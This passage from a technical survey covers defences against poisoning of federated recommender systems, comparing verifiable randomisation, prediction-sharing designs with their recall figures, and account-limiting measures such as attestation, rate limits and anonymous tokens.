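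*Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy* (2019) concludes that preventing this kind of manipulation requires some cryptography. Kato, Cao and Yoshikawa (2021) built a cryptographic protocol to do this in *Preventing Output-Manipulation in Local Differential Privacy using Verifiable Randomization Mechanism*. Suppose the possible answers are A, B and C, and a phone should send the true one half the time and each of the others a quarter of the time. A phone whose answer is A encrypts the list A, A, B, C in random order and proves that the list has the right make-up. The collector opens one entry, and the phone can't tell which. The phone therefore can't choose the message, but it can still start from a false answer, a problem Kato and colleagues leave to future work. The protocol's time and bandwidth generally increase with the number of possible answers, which would matter for a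 large catalogue.

Attackers can also tamper with the randomisation, which *PEEL* (2025) calls rule poisoning. The client changes the randomiser's settings but reports the agreed privacy budget, so an audit of the budgets finds nothing wrong. A proof of the whole randomisation step, like the one by Kato and colleagues, should prevent this too.

Forcing clients to follow the protocol would protect a recommender less than it would protect a survey, where a false answer carries no more weight than an honest one. A client can follow the protocol and still use a fake history, which can link an obscure item to popular ones so that the item reaches many more people than there are fake users.

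### Sending predictions instead of parameters

Another approach is to stop sharing the model. Yuan, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Hide Your Model*, describe a recommender in which phones and server exchange only predicted scores. Their main aim was to keep a company's model secret from its competitors. Each round has four steps:

1. The phone trains a small recommender of its own on the user's interactions and on any scores the server has sent.
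2. It uploads its predicted scores, between 0 and 1, for a random selection of the items it trained on.
3. The server trains a separate, usually more powerful model on everyone's scores, as if they were ratings.
4. The server sends each phone its own predictions for 30 other items.

The table gives recall for the top 20 items. NeuMF is a simple neural recommender, and NGCF is a graph-based one. The phones use NeuMF in both prediction-sharing rows.

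| System | MovieLens-100K | Steam-200K | Gowalla |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central training, NGCF | 18.8% | 37.8% | 4.2% |
| Prediction sharing, NGCF on the server | 16.2% | 34.8% | 3.5% |
| Central training, NeuMF | 13.6% | 30.3% | 2.1% |
| Prediction sharing, NeuMF on the server | 13.2% | 25.5% | 2.0% |
| Best of three older federated systems | 11.9% | 24.4% | 1.6% |

Much of the advantage over the older systems comes from the better model on the server. With NeuMF on both sides, the gain on Steam is only one percentage point. Traffic falls by more. On Steam, a phone sends about 1.2 kilobytes per round, compared with 1.3 megabytes for the original federated collaborative filter of Ammad-ud-din and colleagues.

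Yuan and colleagues tested accuracy, traffic and privacy, but not poisoning. *PTF-FSR* (Yuan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) extends the design to sequential recommenders.

The design removes most of what a model poisoner relies on. The client never receives the server's item vectors, which nearly all the promotion attacks need. It can't send a row of length 50, because the server can reject any score outside the range from 0 to 1, and it can't invent a user vector, because the server computes its own. A malicious upload is in effect a fake profile with fractional ratings. The attacker's one remaining advantage over an ordinary data poisoner is that it can send different scores in every round.

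The server's replies may also help an attacker who wants to fill a fake profile with popular items. Half of the 30 items the server sends are those whose vectors it has updated most often, and these are probably the popular ones.

Sharing predictions doesn't give obscure items more honest contributors either. *On the Byzantine-Resilience of Distillation-Based Federated Learning* (2024) studies classifiers whose clients all send predictions for the same public examples. If the server averages these predictions and 1% of clients are malicious, they can shift a predicted probability by at most one percentage point. In *Hide Your Model*, each client sends scores for different items. With the default settings on Steam, a game that nobody owns would receive low scores from roughly 25 honest clients per round, so 40 malicious clients (about 1% of the total) could outnumber them.

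The server also sees each person's scores individually, which a secure sum would prevent. When phones uploaded scores for every item they had trained on, the server could identify the items the person had chosen almost perfectly, with an F1 score of at least 0.97. Uploading a random selection and swapping some high and low scores reduced the F1 score to between 0.40 and 0.45. On Steam, these changes also lowered a ranking measure from 0.249 to 0.231. The swapped scores would also make fake profiles harder to recognise.

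### Limiting accounts

Fake interactions get past all these defences, so the number of accounts an attacker can run matters more. Limiting accounts also works against crafted updates, but less well, since PoisonFRS needed only one fake client on the Steam dataset. A service that limits accounts therefore remains open to model poisoning unless it also restricts what clients can upload.

Accounts used to be cheap. Cao and colleagues cite an older study of underground markets in which a Hotmail account cost between $0.004 and $0.03 and a phone-verified Google account between $0.03 and $0.50. At those prices, the 10,000 accounts that Mao and colleagues consider hard to obtain would have cost $300 to $5,000 with phone verification. That excludes the cost of running them undetected, and current prices may be very different. Farhadkhani and colleagues note that Facebook reported removing around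 6 billion fake accounts in 2019.

Attestation can make an attack more expensive by tying each account to a physical phone. Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate $25 per phone, so the 188 fake users in the FedRecAttack paper's Steam test would need about $4,700 worth of hardware. But families share devices, and people who replace a phone or buy a used one would need a way to transfer or reset the link.

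Rate limits are easier to introduce. A limit on how often an account can upload would slow PoisonFRS, which pulls its target towards the same point every round, but honest clients would also contribute less often. A limit on interactions would hardly affect the fake profiles in the FedRecAttack tests, because they have 30 items and the average Steam user has 31. A waiting period for new accounts would delay both attacks, but the recommender would also learn real newcomers' tastes later.

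Identity checks are the strictest option. Farhadkhani and colleagues say that safe training arguably requires signed data, which provably comes from a known source, but add that real people also have reasons to misreport what they like. For example, a seller's friends and employees would pass an identity check but might still overrate the seller's products.

These limits work against the privacy that keeping interactions on phones is meant to protect. An identity check links a legal name to an account whose uploads can reveal what its owner watched, and it excludes people who lack the required documents. Even a simple rate limit requires recognising the same account from one round to the next. In *FastPFRec*, intermediaries hide the source of each upload from the server, so they would have to track accounts themselves.

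Anonymous tokens can reduce the loss of privacy. A separate organisation checks that someone is a real person and signs a token without seeing its serial number. The server accepts each token once per period and can't connect it to a name or to the person's earlier tokens. But because the server can't link uploads from the same account, it can't ban an account after discovering an attack or work out which of that account's past updates to undo.
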